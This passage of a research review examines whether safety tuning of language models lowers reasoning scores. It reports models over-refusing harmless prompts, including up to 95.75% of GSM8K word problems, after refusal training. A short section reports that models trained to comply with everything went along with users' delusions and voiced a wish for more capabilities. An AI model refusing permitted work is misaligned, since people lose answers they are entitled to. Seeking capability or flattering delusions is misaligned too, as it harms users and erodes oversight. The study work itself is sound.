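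Helpfulness training alone also raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it to below 50% on HH-RLHF. The results probably differ because the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness pairs are mostly benign, so the helpfulness and harmlessness labels often favour the same kind of answer.

### How strong a safety signal can be

After one stage of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin was about 23 times the helpfulness margin. With $\beta$ at 0.3, this means the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers grew by about 47 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. Relative to the rejected answer, the preferred one became about 8 times as likely for a typical helpfulness pair and more than $10^{20}$ times as likely for a typical harmlessness pair.

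Bhandari and colleagues attribute the large margin to the data, in which many pairs set a refusal-style answer against a clearly unsafe one. Easily separated pairs also occur outside safety. When they trained the same model to prefer longer, more detailed answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the margin reached 4.048 after about 69 updates, compared with 281 updates in the safety experiments. Training it to follow instructions on UltraFeedback gave a margin of 8.195 after 875 updates.

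The group's other experiments show that goals besides safety can also interfere with an earlier one. When the group trained a model to prefer coherent answers and then longer ones, its accuracy on the coherence pairs fell from 66.0% to 57.0%, close to the losses in helpfulness accuracy after harmlessness training. On UltraFeedback, training for instruction following and for honesty improved both, whichever came first. Instruction-following training alone brought accuracy on the honesty pairs to 84.3%, because both labels reward much the same qualities. Interference therefore seems to depend on how closely the second goal matches the first, and harmlessness and helpfulness match poorly on HH-RLHF.

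### Whether the two goals push the weights in opposite directions

One explanation for the interference is that training for harmlessness directly reverses the weight changes that helpfulness training made. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with gradients. The gradient of a training loss is the direction in which a small weight change would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

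During the second stage of each run, the group compared the gradients for the current and earlier goals on a fixed batch of pairs. The average cosine between them ranged from −0.007 to 0.028 across the eight runs, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The adapter's net change in the second stage was also nearly at right angles to its position after the first.

This makes strong, direct opposition unlikely but doesn't identify what caused the losses. LoRA at this rank has about 84 million trainable weights, and two unrelated directions in a space of that size are almost always close to perpendicular. The effects of small negative cosines can also add up over hundreds of updates. Bhandari and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and mention several other possible causes, including gradual drift and the lack of earlier data in the second stage.

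In their measurements, the second stage on PKU-SafeRLHF moved the adapter weights by 9.1% of their size when the goal was harmlessness and 9.3% when it was helpfulness, despite the enormous difference in margins. Across the four datasets, the weights moved further with more updates, from about 5% in the short HelpSteer2 runs to 16% on UltraFeedback. Safety data therefore did not move the weights further than helpfulness data given the same number of updates. The model's answers could still have changed by different amounts, because weight changes of the same size can affect them differently.

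All of these results are based on the probabilities that models assign to pre-written answers. Bhandari and colleagues did not have the models generate text or test their reasoning. A model that loses 68.8% of its helpfulness margin has lost much of a learned preference for one style of chat answer over another, but it might still solve as many GSM8K problems as before.

### Agents trained for safety, helpfulness or both

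*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by Benjamin Plaut, has more closely matched safety and helpfulness data. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts as an agent with simulated tools, such as a medical records system. Most requests are legitimate but carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without specifying the new dose.

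Plaut had 27 model versions attempt every task, and a separate model scored each of the 3,888 attempts from 0 to 3 for safety and again for helpfulness. He built both safety pairs and helpfulness pairs from these attempts, so the two sets cover the same tasks and model versions. In each pair, the preferred attempt scored at least two points higher than the rejected one. The sets are also similar in size, with 11,073 safety pairs and 10,151 helpfulness pairs using one scoring model, and 13,380 and 12,889 using another. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data ($R^2=0.01$), so neither label was the reverse of the other.

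He used these pairs to run DPO with LoRA on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, repeating each run with three random splits. He graded the results with the scoring model that had not supplied the training labels, which reduces the chance that a model did well by learning one scoring model's biases.

Across all the training runs, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. A linear fit between their changes had an $R^2$ of 0.77. Training on the average of the two scores gave a result on the same line, even though the pool contained attempts that scored well on both. Plaut had far fewer pairs for this combined goal (2,093 and 3,580), so a lack of data may partly explain the failure to improve both.

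To compare the two orders of training, he measured how much of the first stage's effect survived the second. Let $S$ stand for safety training alone, $H$ for helpfulness training alone, and $S,H$ for safety followed by helpfulness. The persistence of safety is

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

A value of 1 means that the second stage removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than with helpfulness training alone. Safety persistence averaged 84% at both settings of $\beta$. Helpfulness persistence after later safety training averaged 11% at $\beta=0.05$ and 4% at $\beta=0.1$, and neither differs reliably from zero.

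Bhandari and colleagues found an imbalance in the same direction on both of their safety datasets, so in both studies later safety training tended to displace helpfulness more than later helpfulness training displaced safety. Plaut has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was simply ineffective. The original models also had less room to improve on helpfulness, with scores of 2.17 to 2.69 from one of the scoring models, compared with 1.39 to 1.74 for safety. Limited room can't be the whole explanation, because helpfulness training also recovered little after safety training had lowered helpfulness.

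The scoring also affects how to interpret the trade-off. A total refusal typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while an agent that finishes the task unsafely gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. On the metformin task, Qwen 2.5 7B originally made up a new dose and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 and 2. It lost a point of helpfulness for asking, which a careful assistant should do and which is not a sign of weaker reasoning. Plaut did not test mathematics, science or general knowledge, so his data cannot show whether those abilities changed.

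### Reasoning scores after different preference datasets

The broadest comparison of preference datasets on reasoning scores is an older one, from 2024. Ivison and colleagues tuned Tülu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2, and measured reasoning as the average of its scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. Their safety score averages the results of two tests, one for toxic text and one that penalizes both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

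They also compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, reducing the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. Chatbot Arena, which contains volunteers' votes on chat answers, has only 20,465 pairs. The starting model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 91.8 on safety.

| Dataset | Reasoning after DPO | Reasoning after PPO | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
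| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.2 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

HH-RLHF is the only one of the five datasets with a dedicated set of harmlessness pairs, although Ivison and colleagues did not separate them from its helpfulness pairs. After DPO, the relative score of the model trained on HH-RLHF depended on the comparison dataset. It scored 3.3 points below the model trained on UltraFeedback, which suggests a negative $D$, but 1.8 points above the one trained on Nectar, a large set of AI-ranked chat answers. The gap was 0.2 points against StackExchange, which uses votes from question-and-answer forums. Researchers who compare one safety dataset with one helpfulness dataset could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of safety.

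The training method mattered as much as the data. On Nectar, the reasoning score was 5.4 points higher with PPO than with DPO. On HH-RLHF, the score ended slightly below its starting point with DPO and slightly above it with PPO. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the models answer rather than from new ability.

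More training on HH-RLHF seemed to do more harm. With the full dataset of 158,530 pairs, DPO brought the reasoning score down to 46.0, the lowest of the 14 datasets. The MMLU scores of all 14 models were within about one point of each other.

Preference tuning can improve reasoning without reducing safety. Training on UltraFeedback left safety unchanged and improved reasoning by more than the 2.4 points gained with Chatbot Arena data, which lowered safety by 24.5 points. Across the 12 runs that did not use the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the correlation between safety and reasoning is only about −0.14. However, safety scores in those runs all lie between 89.5 and 93.1, so they cannot show how a much larger increase in safety would affect reasoning.

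A newer experiment gives an idea of how much general ability a model loses after heavy preference tuning on general data. In *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten epochs of DPO lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score from 62.69 to 61.76, or about 130 questions out of 14,000. GSM8K stayed at 49.51 and the science test ARC-Challenge at 63.65. The results table labels the starting model "Base", but it appears to be the instruction-tuned version, which the group used in its other long DPO runs.

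The MMLU loss is statistically clear but quite small, considering that ten epochs is far more repetition than most recipes use. The other two results need more caution because it would be surprising for both scores to stay the same to two decimal places after so much training, especially as the model's accuracy on 22,267 factual questions fell from 47.8% to 42.9%. The paper is mainly about confident errors after DPO, and these three benchmarks are a secondary check.

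The same group also compared UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF, using 3,000 pairs from each and one epoch of DPO. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 47.8% to 47.2% after UltraFeedback and to 47.5% after HH-RLHF, so the dataset with harmlessness pairs did not lower accuracy more. The largest margin during training was 36.71 on UltraFeedback and 9.03 on HH-RLHF, whereas HH-RLHF should have had the larger margin if safety data always gave the stronger signal. But the group did not separate the harmlessness pairs either, and the questions tested factual recall rather than multi-step reasoning.

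### Safety training compared with code and finance

The clearest evidence against safety tuning being especially harmful to general abilities comes from *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They used SFT to train three separate LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured how each affected the model's general abilities. They trained the safety adapter on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, and the code and finance adapters on 4,000 examples each from the instruction datasets CodeAlpaca and Finance-Alpaca.

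The safety adapter did the least damage. The comparison appears only as a chart, but the main experiments include scores for LoRA safety training on the same model. MATH-500 went from 45.8 to 45.6, a difference of one question, while MMLU fell from 54.48 to 53.49 and HumanEval from 68.63 to 68.40. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 18.30% to 0.45%, so the small losses did not come from weak safety training.

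This comparison is better controlled than the before-and-after studies of reasoning models because it fixes the starting model, the number of examples and the training method. The code and finance runs are a rough SFT counterpart to helpfulness tuning, since their answers are useful replies to ordinary requests. If safety content were inherently more damaging than other content, the safety adapter should have done the most harm.

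Mou and colleagues explain the result by how much each update overlaps with what the model already does. They broke down each weight matrix into the main input directions it responds to, and did the same for the change training made to it. The safety update overlapped least with the original directions. They interpret this to mean that code and finance are more entangled with the model's existing knowledge, so changing them disturbs more.

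A simpler explanation may be the training data. The safety adapter learned from jailbreak prompts, which look nothing like mathematics or knowledge questions, whereas the other two adapters learned new ways to answer ordinary questions. The code and finance answers may also have been worse than Llama 3.1's own, so the model could have picked up a poorer style that carried over to the tests. Mou and colleagues did not train a safety model on ordinary prompts or rewrite the code and finance answers in Llama's style, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

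The finding also applies only to LoRA. When the group trained all the weights of the same model on the same safety data, its MATH-500 score fell from 45.8 to 32.6. The group did not report full-weight runs on code or finance, which might have caused losses just as large. Every adapter was trained with SFT, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

### Training a model to comply with everything

Training a model to be more compliant can also have side effects. Some developers train "helpful-only" models, which are meant to carry out every request, however harmful, and use them mainly to test for dangerous capabilities that an ordinary assistant would refuse to demonstrate.

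Simple versions of training models to comply with harmful requests generalize badly. When researchers trained Qwen and Claude Haiku models this way, using SFT and reinforcement learning, the models often went along with users' delusions, and some expressed a wish for greater capabilities. They often said they regretted a harmful answer when the user asked about it afterwards. The researchers saw no severe misalignment after SFT on the same amount of benign data, so the harmful content seems to have been responsible. Adding examples that gave the model a consistent character reduced many of these problems.

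This is very different from ordinary helpfulness tuning. The results show that training other than safety tuning can also have effects beyond its target. They don't show whether learning to comply with everything lowers reasoning scores, because the training also included mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies trains one model on the safety labels and another on the helpfulness labels of the same answer pairs, then tests both on reasoning. Such an experiment may never have been published. PKU-SafeRLHF has the necessary labels, but Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest several difficulties in using them.

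Only pairs with opposite safety and helpfulness labels can separate the two goals, because both runs learn the same thing from a pair whose labels agree. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with opposite labels between their two training sets. In such pairs, the more helpful answer is often the one that complies with a harmful request, so a helpfulness run on those pairs alone would resemble helpful-only training.

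Safety pairs also have much larger margins than helpfulness pairs, so a larger loss of reasoning after the safety run could come from clearer labels rather than from what the labels reward. Besides matching the runs on KL divergence, researchers could select safety pairs that are as hard to tell apart as the helpfulness pairs and have answers of similar length.

Plaut's agent data avoid some of these problems because the requests are mostly legitimate and the two scores are nearly independent. He has already trained four models separately for safety and for helpfulness, with matched tasks, similar numbers of pairs and three random splits. Running GSM8K and MMLU on those models would estimate $D$ directly, but only for safety in the sense of acting carefully, which differs from refusing harmful requests.

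## Error analysis: refusals and missing answers counted as wrong

A reasoning score is the share of questions where the scoring program finds the right answer in the model's reply. A model can lose points by reasoning badly, but also by refusing the question, stopping before it reaches an answer, or writing the answer in a form the program can't read. Safety tuning could therefore lower a mathematics score by adding refusals, without making the model worse at mathematics. Helpfulness tuning shouldn't add refusals, and this difference alone could make $D$ negative.

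A score $S$ is the product of two quantities: the share of questions that the model answers in a readable form, $c$, and its accuracy on those questions, $a$. The drop from a starting score $S_0$ to a later score $S_1$ then has two parts:

$$S_0-S_1=(c_0-c_1)\,a_0+c_1\,(a_0-a_1)$$

The term with $c_0-c_1$ is the loss from answering fewer questions, and the term with $a_0-a_1$ is the loss from answering less accurately. Suppose a model answers every question and scores 60%, then scores 48% after safety tuning. It may have refused a fifth of the questions and been as accurate as before on the rest, or it may have answered every question and got another 12% of them wrong. Most published results include only $S$, so readers can't tell which happened.

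### When one test collapses and the others hold

Mou and colleagues did little harm to general abilities with their LoRA safety training. They also trained all the weights of four chat models on only the same jailbreak prompts. They did this separately with SFT on GPT-4's safe replies and with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. MT-Bench, the last column below, is a set of 80 chat conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10.

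| Model | Training | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 | 7.43 |
| | SFT | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 | 6.06 |
| | DPO | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 | 7.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 | 6.55 |
| | SFT | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 | 3.08 |
| | DPO | 0.16 | 0.6 | 21.70 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 | 7.65 |
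| | SFT | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 | 6.64 |
| | DPO | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.55 | 7.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 75.49 | 74.8 | 81.22 | 8.17 |
| | SFT | 45.18 | 59.4 | 71.55 | 7.07 |
| | DPO | 68.79 | 74.0 | 70.18 | 8.26 |

After DPO, Llama lost more than three-quarters of its MMLU score but solved as many MATH-500 problems as before. It would be strange for a model to forget most of its school and university knowledge and still do competition mathematics and hold a conversation as well as it did. Mou and colleagues read the replies of models trained on safety data alone and found that the models often refused harmless instructions, but the researchers don't report a rate.

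Refusals could account for the whole MMLU drop. If Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 54.48%, a score of 11.83% would mean that it answered about 22% of all questions ($11.83/54.48$) and failed to answer the other 78%.

Even without this assumption, the score limits how much of the test Llama could have answered. MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing gets about 25% right, well above Llama's 11.83. If Llama did at least as well as chance on the questions it answered, it answered at most 47% of the test. If it got every question it answered right, it answered about 12%. Between 53% and 88% of its replies therefore contained no usable answer. Mistral's score of 0.16 after DPO amounts to about 22 correct answers out of 14,042, so by the same reasoning it gave a usable answer to fewer than 1% of the questions.

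"No usable answer" covers more than refusals. Mou and colleagues asked for a single letter and gave credit only if the reply started with the correct one, so "The answer is B" scored zero even when B was right. They show one multiple-choice question on which Llama, after DPO, both ignored the required format and chose the wrong answer. Some of the loss may therefore be real, though one example isn't enough to show how common this was.

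The strict rule probably lowered the starting score too. When the group mixed 12,000 general instruction examples into the safety data for SFT, Llama's MMLU score rose to 63.41, nine points above its starting score. The extra examples more likely taught the model to start its answers with a letter than taught it that much about law, history and science.

In another experiment, the group introduced the jailbreak types in the data over three rounds of full-weight DPO. Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 53.26, 52.87 and finally 44.65, while its MATH-500 score went from 45.8 to 46.4, 45.2 and 47.6. Again, almost all of the loss was on MMLU, and most of it came in the last round.

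Mistral's results are harder to interpret because DPO lowered every score. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 56.70% to 0.05%, but the group also reported that the model could no longer hold a useful conversation. Either refusing nearly everything or writing broken text would produce this pattern. The damage was more selective after SFT, when MATH-500 fell from 50 correct answers to 2 but HumanEval fell by little more than a point. HumanEval prompts are unfinished programs that look nothing like chat requests, so the model may have refused questions in ordinary language while still completing code.

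Qwen2.5-7B is the best candidate for a real loss of reasoning. It kept nearly all of its MMLU score, so it had not become generally unwilling to answer, but it solved 54 fewer MATH-500 problems after SFT and 24 fewer after DPO. The SFT loss is about 3.6 standard errors, while the DPO loss is about 1.6 and could be chance. But if the model failed to answer about 15% of the problems, that would explain the whole SFT loss. A long MATH-500 solution is also more likely to end without a readable answer than a single-letter MMLU response.

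After DPO, Llama and Mistral had their largest drops on MMLU, the smaller Qwen on MATH-500 and the larger Qwen on HumanEval. The larger Qwen lost 11 points on HumanEval but kept its mathematics score. If safety data damaged one shared reasoning ability, the losses should have been more alike.

### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Training data for refusals usually contains only harmful requests, but models can also learn from it to refuse harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of its training prompts asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Besides the criminal intent, the prompt contains a polite instruction to explain some steps and mentions an office, a cabinet and some documents. SFT raises the probability of a refusal given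 the whole prompt, and the data doesn't mark which words made the refusal appropriate. Any of the harmless words can therefore become what the paper calls a refusal trigger.

To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to keep only the harmless content. The filing-cabinet prompt became a question about retrieving office documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then produced three looser versions of each rewrite, the last of which could drop any of the original details. The group trained an "uncensored" Llama 3, which someone had already modified to stop it refusing, and measured how often it refused these harmless requests.

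| Harmless request | Before training | SFT on refusals and ordinary answers | SFT on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful prompt | 3.63% | 71.37% | 100.00% |
| Same details in other words | 3.23% | 70.56% | 100.00% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 64.26% | 99.60% |
| Very different | 2.01% | 45.38% | 96.39% |

After training on mixed data, the model refused less often as requests became less similar to the training prompts, as the trigger explanation predicts. Similarity hardly mattered when the training data contained only refusals, because the model then refused almost everything.

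A second explanation describes what happens in a single training step. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. Suppose SFT takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make a refusal $y$ more likely after a harmful prompt $x$. To a first approximation, the effect on a different prompt $x'$ is

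$$\Delta \log p(y\mid x')\approx \eta\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$$

Here each gradient points in the direction that makes the model more likely to refuse its prompt. If the two directions are similar, the product is positive and the training step also makes the model more likely to refuse $x'$, although $x'$ was never in the training data. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on $x'$. Lu and colleagues apply this to the first token of the reply, because a reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

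They measured a version of this similarity during SFT on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. It was especially high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process, and training barely changed it. Two of their three models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

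Even for a plainly harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. That figure comes from one prompt and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that probability, the model would sometimes refuse if a test sampled its answers, but would still describe the hurricane if the test always took the most probable token.

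Many training sets include harmless prompts with helpful answers to prevent this, yet over-refusal persists. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason based on how strongly the two kinds of example pull on the weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful examples were very similar to one another, so their effects added up along a few directions. Gradients from harmless examples were more scattered. The combined pull of the harmful examples also matched the direction for refusing a risky-sounding harmless prompt better than the direction for answering it helpfully. For such a prompt, what matters is the refusal margin:

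$$m=\log p(\text{refusal})-\log p(\text{helpful answer})$$

A training step on the harmful examples raises $m$ whenever it multiplies the probability of refusal by a larger factor than the probability of the helpful answer. Training directly on the helpful answer lowers $m$ again, but every harmful example keeps pushing it up.

The same group looked at the model's internal activations and found that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound risky were easy to tell apart at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. They argue that this overlap makes it harder for the model to distinguish the two. This evidence is weaker because they judged the overlap from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that the model still uses.

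### Whether the refusals reach reasoning tests

These explanations work best for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Grade-school word problems don't resemble harmful prompts, and Chen and colleagues found that gradients from plainly harmless prompts had little in common with those from harmful ones. Yet Xue and colleagues measured very high refusal rates on GSM8K, a set of such word problems, after training on a mix of refusals and ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For comparison, the table includes a set of database queries and the hard part of OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

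| Starting model and method | OR-Bench (hard) | GSM8K | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 uncensored, SFT | 16.83% → 99.85% | 0% → 95.75% | 0.8% → 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 uncensored, SFT | 10.39% → 99.55% | 0% → 30.4% | 0% → 74.1% |
| Llama 2, SFT with a compliant opening | 4.93% → 99.85% | 0.23% → 51.18% | 0.3% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3 uncensored, reinforcement learning | 16.83% → 98.48% | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 2.1% |

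In the third row, each refusal in the training data follows a few words of apparent agreement, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. The group counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

A model that refuses 95.75% of GSM8K can score at most 4.25%, however good its arithmetic is. Xue and colleagues don't report accuracy, so we can't tell how well it did on the problems it answered. But the model probably kept its ability, since replacing the Alpaca examples with only 248 harmless ones matched to the refusal triggers cut the refusal rate to 0.99%.

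Refusals on such distant prompts may result from many small updates adding up. A training step on a harmful prompt may make the model only very slightly more likely to refuse a word problem, but hundreds of nearly identical refusals push it in the same direction. The uncensored models may also exaggerate the effect, because they had to learn when to refuse almost from scratch.

The two Llama 3 rows suggest that the training method matters a great deal. Both runs started from the same model and used Alpaca as the ordinary data, and both made the model refuse nearly all the harmful test requests and nearly all the hard OR-Bench prompts. But after SFT the model refused almost every mathematics problem, while after reinforcement learning it refused none. This is probably because reinforcement learning only adjusts replies that the model itself produces and includes a KL penalty, though the experiment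 doesn't test either feature separately. The difference is another reason not to treat the large SFT losses as estimates of the losses RLHF would cause.

A test of over-refusal is therefore a poor guide to performance on a reasoning test. Kim and Kim (2026) reached a similar result in *Refuse without Refusal* by changing the refusals. They used a form of LoRA to fine-tune base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety reply began with a stock refusal and then explained the problem with the request, while in another it contained only the explanation.

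Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in XSTest without the stock sentence and 39% with it. Its GSM8K score hardly differed, at 57.01 without the sentence and 56.56 with it. Removing the sentence lowered Llama's MMLU score by 5.8 points but raised Mistral-7B's by 4.3, so there was no consistent link between refusals and MMLU scores. Kim and Kim put eight worked examples in each GSM8K prompt, which may have made refusals less likely on that test.

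Model families also start with different refusal rates. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 0.80% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's stronger existing tendency to refuse might explain why Mou and colleagues saw MMLU scores collapse in Llama but not in the smaller Qwen. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost 30 points on MMLU after SFT.

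### Unfinished answers and unreadable formats

Training can also lower a score by making a model less likely to finish its answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. One of their methods was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt and favours the better ones. This training combined safety and helpfulness tuning, rewarding safe replies to 800 harmful requests and helpful replies to 200 harmless ones.

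The model solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems before GRPO and 176 after. Only the original model solved 16 of the problems, and only the retrained model solved 6 others. In 15 of the 16 lost problems, the retrained model's reply contained no answer that the program could extract, and 14 of those replies had no final answer at all. The remaining reply gave a readable but wrong answer. The overall drop narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level ($p=0.052$).

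A missing answer can still reflect poor reasoning. The model may have hit a length limit just before the end of a sound solution, or it may have repeated the same steps without ever finding one. Latif and colleagues don't separate these cases. They also don't report whether the original model's six failures were missing answers, so we can't calculate how accurate each version was on the problems it answered.

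The counts also show that the scoring program marked some unfinished replies correct. The retrained model left 49 problems without a final answer but got only 24 wrong, so the program must have found a correct answer in at least 25 of the unfinished replies. A stricter program would have reported a much larger loss from the same text.

The choice of scoring program can change a model's score more than any training discussed so far. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a MATH-500 score of 19.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any safety training, while Mou and colleagues report 71.2 for the same model. The difference is 260 of the 500 problems, which is larger than the DirectRefusal drop that Huang and colleagues measured.

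Mou and colleagues told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, then compared the boxed text with the correct answer. Xie and colleagues used a standard evaluation program with GPT-4o mini as the grader and allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. A chat model rarely needs that many tokens, so the low score more likely comes from the prompt, the extraction or the grading than from the token limit. The reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 81.4 with the same set-up, so correct answers could be marked as correct when they came in the expected form.

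Other scores from Xie and colleagues also suggest that missing answers were counted as wrong. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored 28.7, half the chat model's 57.4, even though it did far better on MATH-500. After SFT on one safety dataset, its MMLU-Pro score was 4.3. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would get about 10% right, and the model must often have failed to give a readable answer. A token limit could well be the cause, since reasoning models write much longer replies.

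Format problems of this size also occur without any safety training. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. It scored the replies with a standard pattern-matching program and with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Human reviewers agreed with the language model 97.5% of the time. For Llama-3-70B on open-ended mathematics, the pattern-matching score was 30.4 points lower than the language model's, and 29.0 of those points came from replies in which the program found no answer. For Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions, it was 23.3 points lower, mostly because the program found the answer but failed to match it to the correct option.

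Comparing a model before and after training cancels out these scoring errors only if the training doesn't change how the model formats its answers. Safety data that contains only short refusals has no examples of boxing an answer or choosing a letter, so training on it probably weakens those habits. Helpfulness data often includes questions with clear final answers, which could strengthen them. Part of any difference in scores between the two kinds of tuning may therefore be due to formatting.

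Counting missing answers as wrong can distort some tests more than others. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that its program failed to extract an answer from fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K replies, because it accepts several formats and falls back on the last number in the reply. On MATH, most extraction failures came from a missing boxed answer. A model that stopped boxing its answers could therefore appear to get worse at competition mathematics but not at grade-school arithmetic.

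### What to report alongside the score

To separate a loss of reasoning ability from failure to answer, a study should report three figures for each reasoning test, before and after training: the share of questions the model refused, the share it left unfinished or answered unreadably, and its accuracy on the rest. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) already sorts replies into correct answers, wrong answers, replies with no extractable answer, and failed runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tracks formatting failures separately to check that they aren't mistaken for reasoning errors. Neither has a separate category for refusals, which a study of safety tuning would need.

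Papers differ in how they treat missing answers in the main score. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* counts them as wrong, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the accuracy figure. The choice made little difference in the second paper, where a manual check found that the program failed on only 1.3% of replies. For Llama after full-weight DPO, leaving them out could change the MMLU score from 11.83 to somewhere near the original 54.48. Counting missing answers as wrong better measures how useful the model is, since a person who gets a refusal has no answer, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring whether the model can still reason.

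Missing answers also distort safety scores, but in the model's favour. Before any retraining, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the harmful requests in one test, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. If Latif and colleagues had counted every missing answer as safe, the unsafe rate would have been 11.7%. A model that has only become less likely to give a final answer can therefore appear safer but worse at reasoning. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model that refused indiscriminately passed every safety measure in the experiment, and the study could not resolve that comparison.

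Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead, because those questions may be the easier ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of 60 easy questions right and 20% of 40 hard ones, for an overall score of 62%. If it then refuses half of the hard questions and nothing else changes, its overall score falls to 58%, but its accuracy on answered questions rises to 72.5%. If its accuracy on the easy questions also fell to 80%, it would still get 65% of the answered questions right, which is above the original 62% even though the model had become worse at the questions it answered.

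Some evidence suggests that refusals aren't random. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about law and safety, models often refused questions about legal rights and obligations, and their accuracy was also lower in that category. The refusals may have lowered that accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the refused questions were harder.

A fairer comparison uses only questions that both versions of the model answered. Researchers can also check the original model's accuracy on the questions that the retrained one refused. If it was about as accurate on those as on the others, the refused questions probably weren't harder than the rest. Another option is to reduce refusals and formatting errors. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of bar-exam questions, found that including an example of the task in the prompt greatly reduced the number of unreadable answers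 from both Llama 2 and Llama 3. For multiple-choice tests, researchers can skip the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. If Llama's MMLU score after safety-only DPO recovered under that method, most of the 43-point drop would be due to failures to answer.

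## Experiments that vary how unfamiliar the safety data is

Much safety data consists of text that the model being trained would almost never write. To make that text likely, training may have to change the model a lot, and some of that change could affect its answers to mathematics and science questions. If this is the main cause of the safety tax, the safety content matters little, and training on refusals in the model's own words should do much less harm. Several groups have tested this by teaching models to refuse with different wordings.

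Researchers call the gap between the training text and the model's own text distribution shift, and they often measure it with perplexity. For a reply of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

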